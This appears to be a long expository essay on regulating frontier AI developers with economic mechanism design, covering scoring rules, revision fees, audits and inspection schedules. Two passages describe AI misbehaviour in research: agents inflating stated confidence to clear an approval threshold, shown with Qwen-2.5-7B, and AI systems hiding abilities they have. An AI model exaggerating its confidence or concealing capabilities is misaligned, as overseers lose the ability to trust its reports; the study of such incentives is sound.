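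Baron (1991), in *Information, Incentives, and Commitment in Regulatory Mechanisms*, derives prices for several cases. Here θ is the firm's cost, so a low θ is good news, and the firm is tempted to overstate it. The best price in a single period is θ + F(θ)/f(θ). If costs lie between 0 and 1 and the density f(θ) is 2θ, which makes high costs more likely than low ones, the price is 1.5θ, or 50 per cent above cost.

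If the firm's cost never changes, the regulator should set the same price in every period. By the end of the first period, the regulator knows the cost exactly and could cut the price to match, but a firm that expected this would have claimed a higher cost at the start. If the cost in the second period is independent of the cost in the first, the price should equal cost from the second period on. Laffont and Tirole (1988) give the intuition that, in this case, the firm doesn't really know more than the regulator about its later costs when it signs the contract.

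In one of Baron's intermediate cases, the firm's cost falls to a random fraction of what it was, with every fraction between 0 and 1 equally likely. The second price should again be 50 per cent above cost. A firm with a first cost of 0.6 charges 0.90, and if its cost then halves to 0.3, it charges 0.45. With independent costs it would charge 0.30. The firm does not know the fraction in advance either, but a firm whose first cost was 10 per cent lower than another's still has a 10 per cent lower cost if both costs fall to the same fraction.

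For AI, this suggests looking at how a surprise changes the differences between developers. A new training method that doubles every model's capability score surprises every developer, but it also doubles the gaps between their scores.

### Splitting news into the predictable and the new

Eső and Szentes (2017), in *Dynamic contracting*, separate new information from old precisely by replacing each later assessment with its rank among the outcomes the developer could have expected beforehand. Suppose one developer expects its model to score about 2 on a test of dangerous capabilities and another expects about 3, and both get a result at the 80th percentile of their own forecast. Their scores differ, but the rank of 0.8 was equally likely for both, so the regulator cannot use it to infer either developer's initial forecast. The regulator can ask for the first assessment and the ranks instead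 of the original scores, because together they contain all the information in those scores.

Eső and Szentes prove that, for any rule the regulator can implement through truthful reports, the developer's expected rent is the same as if the regulator could see every later rank. Their proof considers a developer that lies at the start and then reports its ranks truthfully. Ruling out this one kind of lie is enough to fix the slope of the developer's payoff, and that slope is the same whether or not the regulator sees the ranks.

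The developer earns no rent from new information because the regulator can charge for it before it arrives. Suppose a later permission will cost the public 1 and will be worth either 4 or 0 to the developer, with equal probability whatever the developer's first assessment. The regulator offers the permission at a price of 1. The developer buys it only if it is worth 4, for a gain of 3, so its expected gain is 1.5. The regulator adds 1.5 to the fee it charges with the early claim. The developer still makes the right choice when it learns the permission's value, but at the start it expects no net gain from the permission. It ends up either 1.5 ahead or 1.5 behind, so the scheme works only if the developer can afford the loss.

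Seeing later information can still help a regulator. As Eső and Szentes stress, a regulator that saw the ranks could implement more rules than one that relies on reports. Verifying the assessment itself would help even more, because the assessment is related to the developer's starting point. With such verification, the regulator in the revision-fee example could take away the optimist's whole rent.

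Krähmer and Strausz (2015) showed an exception to this result in *Ex post information rents in sequential screening*. Later information does earn a rent if the early types are discrete, with gaps between them. A developer can then profit by lying early and telling a later lie that is consistent with the first.

For example, suppose a permission will later be worth a + s to a developer, where a is its early type and s is new information that arrives later, evenly spread between 0 and 1. For some developers a is 0, and for the rest it is 0.4. The regulator wants to grant the permission whenever it is worth at least 0.5. If the regulator could see s, a developer with a = 0.4 that claimed a = 0 would get the permission half the time and gain an extra 0.4 each time, so the regulator would have to leave it a rent of 0.2.

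If the regulator cannot see s, it has to charge exactly 0.5 for the permission, because any other price would lead honest claimants near the cut-off to misreport s. The developer that lied about a can now gain by lying about s too. When s is between 0.1 and 0.5, the permission is worth more than 0.5 to it, so it exaggerates s and buys the permission. This raises the rent by 0.08 on average, to 0.28.

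The extra rent shrinks as the gaps between types narrow. Adding nine evenly spaced types between the two reduces it to 0.008, and with a continuous range of types it disappears. A developer's early estimate of a probability can take any value, so later reports should add little rent. But if the developer's early knowledge is mainly whether it has found a powerful new training method, the gap between types could be wide, and the later report could add more rent.

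### Whether the distortion ever ends

Pavan, Segal and Toikka use impulse responses to explain why two earlier papers reached different results. In Besanko's 1985 model, the relationship has unlimited length and the type follows the autoregressive process. The allocation depends only on the first and current types, and it is below the efficient level at every date, though the shortfall keeps shrinking. In Battaglini's 2005 model, the type is either high or low. The allocation becomes efficient once the type turns high, and it stays efficient even if the type later falls.

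If two developers start with different types and then have exactly the same luck, the gap between them under the autoregressive process shrinks to φᵏ of its original size after k periods but never closes. With only two possible types, it can close completely. Suppose a high type stays high with probability 0.9 and a low type turns high with probability 0.3. Any luck good enough to raise the low developer would also keep the high one high. Once the low developer turns high, the two therefore have the same type from then on, and the regulator has no rent left to reduce.

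Until then, the gap closes more slowly. If the low developer has stayed low for one period, the chance that the other is still high is 6/7 (0.86), and after six such periods it is 0.40. The shortfall for a developer that never gets good news falls at the same rate.

If model risk drifts with each round of training, the regulator should gradually relax the restrictions that follow from a weak early claim. If the model instead switches between dangerous and safe, the regulator should lift those restrictions as soon as the developer first truthfully reports that the model has become safe. After that, the conditions should depend only on how dangerous the model is at the time.

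A developer's assessment might also stay the same for a long time until a surprising test result replaces it. The impulse response is then 1 if the assessment has not changed and 0 if it has. With first assessments spread between 1 and 2, as above, a developer whose assessment is still 1.5 would get 1.0 units of deployment, while one whose assessment has moved to 1.49 would get 1.49. The first developer could therefore get more deployment by falsely reporting 1.49. The envelope formula still describes any truthful mechanism, but the permissions calculated from it no longer make truthful reporting the developer's best choice. *Optimal dynamic contracting* (2019) gives a sufficient condition for avoiding this problem. The permissions have to satisfy a simple form of monotonicity across the possible histories of reports, which is easy to check.

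### What the formula needs

The developer's news in each period has to fit into a single number, which news about a frontier model rarely does. One round of testing may cover hacking, biology and the strength of the safeguards, and a developer that sees all the results together can choose a combination of good results to report and other results to leave out. Pavan, Segal and Toikka point out that truthful reporting is easier to secure when people must report each piece of information before they learn the next. A regulator could therefore require the hacking results before the biology tests begin, provided the developer cannot run the biology tests privately first.

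The regulator must also know the type process. If it believes that φ is 0.5 when it is really 0.9, it will allow for a rent of 2.0 per unit over the seven periods in the table when it should allow for 5.2. Developers with good prospects would then gain by understating them. A regulator without past records for estimating φ needs a mechanism designed for an unknown process.

The envelope formula holds without payments, but the regulator must then make honesty worthwhile through permissions alone. Something other than money can replace payments if it is worth the same to a developer regardless of the developer's private assessment, and if its value simply adds to the value of deployment. A faster review probably wouldn't qualify, because a developer with a more valuable model gains more from an early release.

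Audits change the rent formula. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) applies the same approach to AI agents, with the AI system instead of its developer holding the private information. A system can hide an ability it has but cannot demonstrate one it lacks. When evidence limits false claims in only one direction, the argument from two developers copying each other loses one of its two limits. Tian therefore adds a term, called a verification rent, to the usual rent. Developers that might hide a dangerous capability but couldn't fake one are in a similar position.

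The condition that matters most for model risk concerns who wants to deploy. Take two developers at their last report, with values θ_H > θ_L, permissions q_H and q_L, and payments p_H and p_L. Neither gains by copying the other if

θ_H q_H − p_H ≥ θ_H q_L − p_L and θ_L q_L − p_L ≥ θ_L q_H − p_H.

Adding the two gives (θ_H − θ_L)(q_H − q_L) ≥ 0, so the regulator must allow at least as much deployment to the developer that values it more. The regulator wants this if danger makes deployment less valuable to the developer. Without liability for harm, though, the hacking skills that make a model dangerous may make it more profitable to release. The regulator would then want to allow the least deployment to the developer that values it most, and no schedule of fees can achieve that through reports alone.

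## Eliciting a probability of harm and its revisions

In the envelope formula, the developer's private assessment was how much a unit of deployment is worth to it. Nobody else observes this value, so the regulator can only infer it from the developer's choices. A risk assessment, by contrast, is a belief about an event. If a developer thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that its model will cause a serious incident within a year, the regulator can wait a year, see whether the incident happened, and make payments depend on both the forecast and the result. The revision fee was a crude version of this, since the developer paid only if the dangerous capability emerged.

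### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule is a payment formula that rewards a probability forecast according to what then happens. The best known is the quadratic rule, or Brier score, which Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasters without tempting them to hedge. If r is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the developer receives

K[1 − (r − x)²],

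where the scale K sets how much money is at stake. A developer that believes the probability is p expects to receive

K[1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²].

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when r equals p. Honesty is therefore the single best choice, which makes the rule what economists call strictly proper. Misreporting has an expected cost of K times the square of the difference between r and p. With K at $1 million, a developer that believes 15 per cent and reports 10 per cent expects to lose $2,500 more than if it had reported honestly.

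The quadratic rule is equivalent to offering the developer many simple choices. Suppose the regulator draws a number B at random between 0 and 1 and lets the developer choose between B dollars for certain and one dollar if the event happens. The developer should take the bet whenever its probability is above B. If it states its probability r before the draw and the regulator then uses r to choose for it, the average payment is rx + (1 − r²)/2, which is half the quadratic score plus a term that the report cannot change. The revision fee offered developers only one such cut-off, so it revealed only whether their probability was above or below it, whereas a scoring rule covers every cut-off and therefore reveals the probability itself.

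All this assumes that the developer cares only about its average payment. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) explains that a rule that is proper for such a developer may not be proper for one that dislikes risk. Under the quadratic rule, a risk-averse developer would move its report towards 50 per cent, where the payment is the same whether or not harm occurs. The usual remedy is to pay in lottery tickets for a fixed prize, but Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, in *Belief Elicitation*, found error rates above 40 per cent when they explained the incentives of such a scheme to participants.

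### What the developer expects to learn

A regulator could apply the quadratic rule twice, before and after testing, and get an honest probability each time. But it would still not know how much the developer had expected the tests to reveal. *Dynamic Belief Elicitation* (Chambers and Lambert, 2021) shows how to elicit this as well, with payments that depend only on the reports and the final outcome.

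An earlier version of the paper, Chambers and Lambert (2018), describes two people about to sit a pass-fail test, each of whom thinks they have a 50 per cent chance of passing. One expects to have no better idea after sitting the test, while the other expects to know for certain. The experimenter offers each a choice between $6 now and the right to choose, after the test but before the result, between two bets: $10 for a pass or $10 for a fail. The first person would still be guessing, so the later choice is worth only $5 to them and they take the $6. The second expects to know which bet will win, so they turn down the $6 for a certain $10.

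The same offer would separate two developers that both see a 20 per cent chance of a dangerous capability. A developer that plans only token tests would later bet against the capability and expect $8, while one whose tests will show whether the capability exists expects $10. The first would therefore prefer a sure $9, and the second would prefer the bet.

The regulator needs to know this when it decides whether to wait. A month's delay may be worthwhile if the tests will settle the question, but not if they will reveal nothing. In their *Supplement to "Dynamic Belief Elicitation"* (2021), Chambers and Lambert show that probabilities of the final outcome alone are enough only for a degenerate class of decisions that unfold over time.

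To elicit the full picture, let P be the probability that the developer will hold after testing, and let F be the distribution of P as the developer sees it today. The developer reports F. The regulator then draws two numbers, A and B, at random between 0 and 1. The developer gets A immediately if A is at least

E_F[max(B, P)].

Otherwise, the developer chooses, after testing, between B for certain and a payment of 1 if the event happens. The expression has the same form as the value of Courty and Li's refund contract, with B as the refund. The table shows the expression's value for three developers that all start at 20 per cent.

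| Belief expected after testing | B = 0.2 | B = 0.5 | B = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| still 20% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 10% (four times in five) or 60% | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| 0% (four times in five) or 100% | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

The slope of this value in B equals the chance that the later belief will be below B, so the values for all B together determine F. The developer reports without knowing A and B. If it misstates F, the regulator makes the wrong choice on its behalf for some draws of A and B.

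With more rounds of testing, the choices become nested menus. The simplest menu is a list of bets on the outcome, the next level is a list of those lists, and so on. The developer narrows the choice at each round until a single bet remains. The regulator draws a menu at random and keeps it secret. At each round it asks for the developer's current beliefs, including beliefs about what it will believe later, and picks the best submenu for a developer with those beliefs. Chambers and Lambert prove that honesty is the only best strategy at every round if the random draw can come arbitrarily close to any finite menu. The draw needs this much variety. An obvious extension of the two-number scheme to a third stage fails because, for some pairs of different beliefs, each choice it offers has the same value under both. In the supplement, they add deadlines to the menus so that the choices also reveal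 when the developer expects to learn.

A developer planning capability tests, then attacks on its safeguards, and then a limited release would report a tree of the beliefs it might hold after each step. The tree would show which steps the developer expects to be informative. If the developer publicly calls its safeguard tests rigorous but its tree hardly branches at that step, it does not expect those tests to change its mind.

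These schemes do not require the regulator to know the developer's type process, because the developer reports it. But they aren't designed to keep payments low, and they take the developer's learning as given. A developer that holds the later choice gains by testing more thoroughly, because better information makes that choice more valuable. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (Libgober and Li, 2023) studies how to design rewards when learning takes effort.

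Chambers and Lambert prove that scoring the later report against the outcome and the early report against the later one cannot ensure that both reports are honest. A small change to an honest later report barely worsens the first score, because the loss grows with the square of the change, but it can improve the second score in proportion to the change. Suppose a developer pays (r₁ − x)² for the error in its later report r₁, where x is the outcome, and (r₁ − r₀)² for departing from its early report r₀. If it first reported 10 per cent and now believes 30 per cent, it minimises its expected payment by reporting 20 per cent. A revision fee has the same flaw if it depends on the developer's own later report, but not if it depends on a verified result.

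### Why one prediction can be enough

Many regulators cannot pay for forecasts. They can only grant or withhold something, such as permission for a developer to rely on its own tests. *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters* (Deb, Pai and Said, 2018) studies this case with the example of a politician who wants to hire a good election forecaster for the next campaign and can watch forecasters' predictions during the current one. Each forecaster knows whether they are skilled or unskilled. Both kinds want to be hired and receive a series of hints about the election result, but the skilled forecaster's hints are right more often.

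If the politician could see the hints, she would look for consistency as well as accuracy, since a skilled forecaster's hints agree with each other more often. When she has to rely on reports, consistency is no evidence of skill, because anyone can repeat the same prediction. Deb and colleagues show that the best rule without randomness picks a date, asks for a single prediction, hires the forecaster if it comes true, and ignores everything the forecaster says later.

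The proof relies on a yes-or-no decision leaving only four options. Once all the reports are in, the politician can hire the forecaster regardless of the result, never hire, hire only if candidate X wins, or hire only if X loses. If any series of reports guaranteed hiring, every forecaster would send it, and forecasters would avoid any series that guaranteed rejection. That leaves the last two options, and choosing between them is a prediction. The rule also can't let some forecasters predict later than others. If reporting "X" early settled the prediction but reporting "not X" left it open, forecasters who favoured X would also report "not X" and decide later.

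The best date is not necessarily the last. Suppose a skilled forecaster's hints are right 90 per cent of the time and an unskilled forecaster's are right 60 per cent of the time, and each predicts the result that most of their hints point to.

| Hints before the prediction | Skilled forecaster correct | Unskilled forecaster correct | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 60.0% | 30.0 |
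| 3 | 97.2% | 64.8% | 32.4 |
| 5 | 99.1% | 68.3% | 30.9 |
| 15 | 100.0% | 78.7% | 21.3 |

With enough hints, even the unskilled forecaster predicts correctly, so a correct prediction is no longer strong evidence of skill. A politician who waits for all 15 hints and asks for the whole record does no better than one who asks only for a prediction at that point.

Randomising the hiring decision can improve on this. With three hints, the politician can offer a choice: predict after the second hint and be hired for certain if correct, or wait for the third and be hired with a chance of five in six if correct. If the first two hints agree, the forecaster predicts at once, because the third could not change the prediction. If they conflict, an immediate prediction has a 50 per cent chance of being correct. Waiting leaves an unskilled forecaster's chance of being hired at 50 per cent (0.6 × 5/6)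 but raises a skilled one's to 75 per cent. Overall, the politician hires 94.5 per cent of skilled forecasters and 60 per cent of unskilled ones, a difference of 34.5 points instead of 32.4. Deb and colleagues prove that some randomness always helps when the series of hints runs more than one period past the best date for a single prediction.

For an AI regulator, this suggests using early claims and updates for different purposes. An early forecast of a model's capabilities is a good test of whether the developer understands its own training methods. By release, most developers may know the answer, so an accurate update is weak evidence of skill, but the regulator still needs it to decide what to do about the model. In Deb and colleagues' setting, the politician gains nothing directly from knowing who will win, so she can ignore late reports. Their result also depends on the outcome having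 only two values. If evaluators graded models from 0 to 4, a more elaborate series of reports might distinguish better between skilled and unskilled developers.

### When the forecast decides the release

A scoring rule is proper only if the developer has no other interest in what it reports. Suppose the regulator permits release when the reported probability of serious harm is at most 10 per cent. A developer believes the probability is 15 per cent, and release is worth $100 million to it. Under the quadratic rule, reporting 10 per cent instead lowers its expected payment by 0.05² × K, or 0.0025K, so K must be at least $40 billion to deter the misreport. A developer that honestly reported 15 per cent would then be $28 billion worse off if the harm occurred than if it did not. With K at $1 billion, every developer with a belief between 10 and 42 per cent would report 10 per cent. The logarithmic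 rule, which pays according to the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, penalises misreporting more heavily at low probabilities, but it would still need a gap of about $14 billion between the two outcomes.

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do et al., 2026) analyses this conflict for AI agents that state their confidence before acting and need approval if it is too low. The paper proves that if the chance of success on some tasks is below the approval threshold, an agent cannot always choose the most useful action while also reporting its confidence accurately and acting without asking. It can do any two of these when approval depends on a sharp threshold and a safer action is always available. The agent exaggerates whenever approval is worth more to it than the score it loses by exaggerating, which is the inequality behind the $40 billion.

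They illustrated this with Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight language model. For each of 100 tasks, they sampled up to 32 answers, each with a confidence level, and selected the one with the highest combined payoff for accuracy and approval. With no bonus for approval, selecting from 32 answers instead of taking the first halved the error in stated confidence. When the bonus had four times the weight of accuracy, the error was 41 per cent higher than with no bonus. On tasks where the model's real success rate was below a threshold of 0.7, about 66 per cent of the selected answers had confidence levels just above the threshold, compared with 19 per cent without selection. The researchers' formula selected the answers, so the experiment shows which answers such a payoff favours but does not show a model deciding to exaggerate.

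Lovén and colleagues show that when the scoring scale is large enough, the regulator's best approval rule is a sharp threshold, even though a threshold gives developers a reason to exaggerate. Approving developers with a probability that falls linearly as reported risk rises would not solve the problem, because it would let through some dangerous models and block some safe ones.

The regulator can allow for the exaggeration by setting a stricter threshold, which Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) calculate in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*. With K at $40 billion, the regulator should permit release only for reports of 5 per cent or less. A developer that believes 10 per cent loses exactly $100 million by reporting 5, which is the most it will accept, and a developer with a higher belief would lose more. The regulator then approves the same models it would if it knew developers' true beliefs, although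 every developer that believes between 5 and 10 per cent reports 5. To set this threshold, the regulator needs to know what release is worth to developers, but not how their beliefs are distributed.

The threshold cannot go below zero, so K must still be at least $100 million divided by 0.1², or $10 billion. If the highest acceptable risk were 1 per cent instead of 10, the minimum would be $1 trillion.

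Catching exaggeration from past records is not much easier. By Lovén and colleagues' formula, about 2,400 forecasts with known outcomes would be enough to detect exaggeration of five percentage points with error rates of 5 per cent. No developer releases that many frontier models. Lovén and colleagues instead suggest that the report come from a separate party that knows what the agent knows but gains nothing from approval. For a developer, this could be an evaluator with full access and no stake in the release.

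A cheaper solution is to change the developer's stake in the decision. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) imagines a weather forecaster advising a mayor on whether to hold a ceremony outdoors or in a banquet hall owned by the forecaster's relative. If the mayor knows how much the forecaster gains from an indoor ceremony, she can add a payment that cancels the bias, and an ordinary scoring rule will then elicit an honest forecast. If she knows the gain only roughly, she can limit the misreporting but not eliminate it.

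The revision fee can do the same for a developer. Suppose a developer must pay $1 billion if it releases its model and the harm occurs. As before, the cut-off is the benefit divided by the fee, so only developers who put the probability of harm below 10 per cent gain from releasing. Honest reporting now leads to the decision each developer wants anyway, so the regulator can add a quadratic rule with a small K to learn the exact probability. The $40 billion was needed to make accuracy alone outweigh the profits from release. The fee is only a fortieth of that, but the developer must be able to pay it after a disaster, and the regulator must have valued the release correctly. If release is actually worth $150 million, developers who put the probability of harm as high as 15 per cent will want to go ahead.

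### When nobody observes the harm

The fee applies only to models that developers release, but scoring every forecast also requires outcomes for models that the regulator refuses. Nobody learns whether a refused model would have caused harm. Lovén and colleagues cite a solution for forecasters with no stake in the decision, in which the regulator takes every possible decision with some probability and gives extra weight to the outcomes of rare decisions. For example, it would release one in a hundred of the models it considers too dangerous and multiply the scores of those forecasts by a hundred. Randomizing may be acceptable when choosing advertising campaigns, but hardly when releasing models that could cause a catastrophe.

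Even for released models, scoring forecasts against the outcome may give a developer little reason to report honestly. If the probability of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent, a developer that reports zero expects to lose only one millionth of K, or $1,000 when K is $1 billion. If the catastrophe does happen, there may be nobody left to pay the penalty. The regulator therefore has to score forecasts against something more frequent and visible, such as reported incidents or the result of an audit.

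The developer then reports its belief about the substitute. Suppose an audit finds a dangerous capability 80 per cent of the time when a model has one and raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when it does not. A developer that believes the chance of the capability is p should forecast a bad audit result with probability

0.05 + 0.75p.

At p = 0.15 this is 16.25 per cent, and a regulator that knows both error rates can recover the 15 per cent from it. But suppose the developer privately knows that its model's problems are hard to find, so the audit will detect them only 40 per cent of the time. Its honest forecast is then 10.25 per cent, from which the regulator would infer a risk of 7 per cent. The developer has still answered truthfully, because it was asked about the audit. The incentive also weakens, because misstating p by five points shifts the audit forecast by only 3.75 points.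 In the $40 billion example, K would have to rise to about $71 billion to compensate.

*Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) makes a similar point about rewards that depend on a statistical test. A menu of such rewards works as a scoring rule whose shape depends partly on the test's error rates, so the regulator only partly controls the incentives. Deb and colleagues also allow for outcomes that are observed imperfectly. If the observed outcome matches the truth 80 per cent of the time, the largest gap in the table falls from 32.4 points to 19.4. At 50 per cent it falls to zero, and they find that screening is impossible without a public outcome.

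A regulator can use a forecast of minor incidents to learn about the risk of catastrophe only if it knows how the two are related, and the developer often controls which incidents become public. Other methods compare the reports of several informed people and need no outcome, but most people with good information about an unreleased model work for the developer.

Chambers and Lambert designed their nested menus for the hardest case, in which the regulator sees nothing until the final outcome. If the regulator can also see an intermediate result, such as that of an audit, an ordinary scoring rule can elicit a joint forecast of that result and the final outcome. Before testing, for example, a developer might report a 25 per cent chance that an audit will break its safeguards, and a probability of serious harm of 40 per cent if it does and 5 per cent if it does not. If the audit breaks the safeguards,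 the regulator can move to 40 per cent without asking again, and needs a further report only for what the developer has learned elsewhere. The regulator can score the 25 per cent forecast as soon as the audit is over. It has to wait to see whether serious harm occurs before it can score either of the other two, and it can only test the one that matches the audit's result.

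## Checking the later update

An audit gives the regulator information that does not come from the developer. Reports alone could distinguish between developers only if those with safer models also valued deployment more. The revision-fee example avoided this problem by assuming the regulator could verify the result of training for free. In reality, testing a frontier model takes skilled staff, computing power and access, so a regulator must choose which reports to check and how often.

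### Which reports need checking

Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) introduced the standard model of this choice. A firm and an investor sign a contract before the firm learns how much its project has earned. Only the firm sees the figure, but an audit reveals it without error at a known cost. The contract states which earnings levels lead to an audit and how much the firm pays in each case.

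The firm must pay the same amount, C, at every level of earnings that does not lead to an audit. If those payments differed, it would always make the smallest one. Where there is an audit, the payment and the cost of the audit must together be less than C, or the firm would pay C to avoid the audit. Townsend shows that, under some further assumptions, the best contract of this kind requires an audit only when earnings fall below a cut-off. An ordinary bond works this way, because the firm pays a fixed sum and investors examine its accounts only if it defaults. An insurance policy with a deductible is another example, where the customer bears small losses and the insurer checks claims for large ones.

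Without audits, the firm would pay C regardless of its earnings, and its report would make no difference. A developer's report that its model is dangerous resembles full payment on a bond. The regulator can accept this report unchecked because it brings safeguards and a fee, so a developer with a safe model has no reason to send it. A "safe" report is more like a claim that the firm cannot pay, so the regulator needs to check it.

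Townsend also shows that random audits can do better than fixed ones, so the investor need not check every report of low earnings. If such a report always leads to an audit, the firm has more reason to be honest than it needs, and the investor can save money by auditing a little less often without tempting the firm to lie. The worse the outcome for a firm caught lying, the rarer audits can be. If there were no limit to how bad that outcome could be, almost no audits would be needed.

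### How often to audit a "safe" report

Penalties have a limit in practice, which economists call limited liability. In the example with the two developers, a developer that claims low risk gains 3 (in millions of dollars) but owes a revision fee r if the dangerous capability emerges. Suppose that only the developer sees whether it has emerged. If it has, a developer that reports it pays the fee and has to add safeguards that cost 10. A developer that reports "safe" instead avoids both unless an audit, which costs the regulator 4, reveals the capability. It then loses 40 in total, including the safeguards and the fee, because the regulator cannot collect more.

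Let a be the probability that the regulator audits a "safe" report. A developer with a dangerous model loses 10 + r by reporting it and expects to lose 40a by hiding it. Honesty is at least as good if

a ≥ (10 + r)/40.

| Revision fee r | Loss from reporting danger | Audit rate needed, perfect audit | Audit rate needed, 80% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 16 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
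| 15 | 25 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| 22 | 32 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 40 | 1.00 | impossible |

Binding a developer more tightly to its early claim gives it more reason to hide bad news later. Any fee from 6 to 30 separates optimists from pessimists, but a fee of 30 requires the regulator to audit every "safe" report. Out of 100 optimists, about 90 will have safe models. The regulator would audit 36 of these at a fee of 6, at a total cost of $144 million, and all 90 at a fee of 30, at a total cost of $360 million. A regulator that wants information more than revenue should choose a fee near the bottom of the range.

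Developers that claimed high risk owe no revision fee, so the regulator needs to audit only a quarter of their "safe" reports. It should therefore audit low-risk claimants more often, even though their models are safer on average.

An advance charge reduces the number of audits because the developer has already paid it when the bad news arrives and cannot get it back by hiding the news. The earlier combination of a charge of 1 and a fee of 4 separated the developers as well as a fee of 6 did, and it lowers the audit rate from 0.40 to 0.35. A charge of 2.5 and a fee of 1 would lower the rate to 0.275, but the optimist would gain only 0.4 from claiming low risk, and a small error in its own assessment might deter it from making the claim.

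If the regulator audits too few reports, the early claim becomes unreliable too. Suppose the fee is 6 but the regulator audits only 30 per cent of "safe" reports. Hiding the capability then costs 12 on average, 2 more than the safeguards alone, so the fee is effectively 2. The pessimist can expect to gain 2 by claiming low risk and hiding any bad news. Both developers will claim low risk and report "safe", so the regulator will learn nothing from either report.

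If an audit detects the capability only 80 per cent of the time, the expected loss from hiding it falls from 40a to 32a, and the audit rate needed at a fee of 6 rises from 0.40 to 0.50. No fee above 22 can work. If detection falls below 40 per cent, even a fee of 6 is too high, however many audits the regulator carries out. False alarms make honest developers lose money too. If one safe model in twenty fails its audit and the penalty is the full 40, an honest developer with a safe model expects to lose 1 at an audit rate of 0.50, which is a third of what the low-risk claim was worth.

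By auditing earlier, the regulator may be able to raise the developer's potential loss above 40. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) distinguishes audits before a decision, which let the planner withhold the whole benefit from a liar, from audits afterwards, when punishment is limited. A developer caught before release could also lose the profits from the release. If this raised its total loss to 160, auditing one "safe" report in ten would be enough at a fee of 6.

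### Surprise inspections and fixed dates

A developer must not know in advance whether the regulator will check its report. If the regulator audits two out of five developers and announces in advance which two, the other three can hide information knowing they won't be audited. When the regulator inspects the same developer repeatedly, it is less obvious whether the dates should also be a surprise.

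Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020, *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*) study a firm that must keep working to maintain quality. They find that a regulator should inspect at regular intervals if it mainly wants information, and at random if it mainly wants to keep the firm working. A firm that has just passed a scheduled review can relax because it knows nobody will look again for some time. Random inspections at a constant rate prevent this. But some of those inspections will come so close together that the second reveals little, and others will be too far apart to keep the regulator informed.

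Self-reporting can make fixed dates the better choice again. In Wagner and Knoepfle's *Relational enforcement* (2021), a firm can fall out of compliance at any time and can choose to admit it. The best arrangement is a regular cycle of inspections, which the regulator suspends while the firm reports non-compliance. As in Townsend's model, the regulator doesn't pay to confirm an admission.

A fixed inspection date works best for problems that will still be there when the inspectors arrive. A developer cannot easily remove a dangerous capability from a model the night before a test, although it might submit a different version. It can much more easily tighten access controls or staff monitoring for a visit and relax them afterwards. It would therefore make sense to test models at known stages of development and inspect working practices without warning.

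*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) considers three ways to time reviews of whether developers follow their own safety policies. A company that chooses when to commission reviews might do so only when the results look favourable. Annual reviews are standard in many industries but may be too infrequent for AI. Reviews could also follow a trigger such as a planned release or a major incident. Staff may use a model for weeks before its release, as they did with Mythos Preview, so a review triggered by the release would come late. A "safe" report filed before wide internal use would allow an earlier check.

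### A lie, a change of mind or bad luck

Suppose a developer claimed that the risk was low, which should mean it put the chance of the capability emerging at 10 per cent. The capability then emerged. The developer may have lied, having believed all along that the chance was 50 per cent. It may have honestly believed 10 per cent at first, then moved to 50 after worrying results during training. Or it may have been unlucky, because one in ten models with a true risk of 10 per cent will have the capability.

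The regulator cannot tell from a single dangerous model whether its developer lied about the risk. If 10 out of every 100 developers that claim low risk are lying, they will produce about 5 dangerous models and the 90 honest ones will produce about 9, so most of the dangerous models will come from honest developers. Treating every developer of a dangerous model as a liar would also discourage reporting, because a developer that loses 40 whether it reports the capability or is caught hiding it gains nothing by reporting.

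A longer record is far more informative. In the table, the regulator is assumed to investigate a developer when the number of dangerous models it had claimed were low-risk reaches a set threshold.

| Low-risk claims on record | Dangerous models that lead to an investigation | Developers that believed 50% investigated | Honest developers investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 5 | 2 or more | 81% | 8% |
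| 10 | 3 or more | 95% | 7% |
| 20 | 6 or more | 98% | 1% |

Twenty claims are enough here because 10 and 50 per cent are far apart, whereas the earlier estimate of 2,400 forecasts was for an exaggeration of only five points. The cases also have to be independent. If a developer trains twenty models by the same new method, one honest misjudgement could make all twenty claims wrong.

Records of later reports help the regulator to recognise honest changes of mind. An honest forecaster's revisions should average zero. If a developer honestly reports a 10 per cent risk for each of 50 models, testing might raise the figure to 50 per cent for 10 of them and lower it to zero for the other 40. The 10 upward revisions of 40 points and the 40 downward revisions of 10 points cancel out. If a developer's revisions are nearly all upward, its early claims were probably too low. The regulator can also check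 the later reports against outcomes, since about half of the models revised to 50 per cent should prove dangerous.

A regulator can also establish what a developer believed by looking at its files. Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2025), in *Contractibility Design*, model contracts in which one side can impose a fine only if it can prove a breach, and must decide beforehand what evidence to collect. For an early claim, that evidence could be dated internal forecasts and test results that the developer must keep. They find that if setting up such evidence has any cost, however small, the best contract uses a limited number of categories instead of a continuous scale. So a regulator might do better to ask for a claim of low or high risk, which it can check against the files, than for an exact percentage.

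Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025), in *Regulating Algorithms*, distinguish the stage of development a rule covers from when the regulator checks compliance. A regulator could require a reasonable assessment before release but examine it only if something goes wrong. It would then ask whether the assessment was reasonable given what the developer knew, and would not treat the harm itself as proof of misconduct. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, explain why judging by results alone is inefficient. If regulators punished every lender with high defaults, even a well-intentioned lender would turn away many good borrowers in case of a recession.

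Neither revisions nor outcomes can show whether a developer is dishonest or bad at forecasting. Bank regulators have the same problem but much more data.

### Banks' forecasts of their own losses

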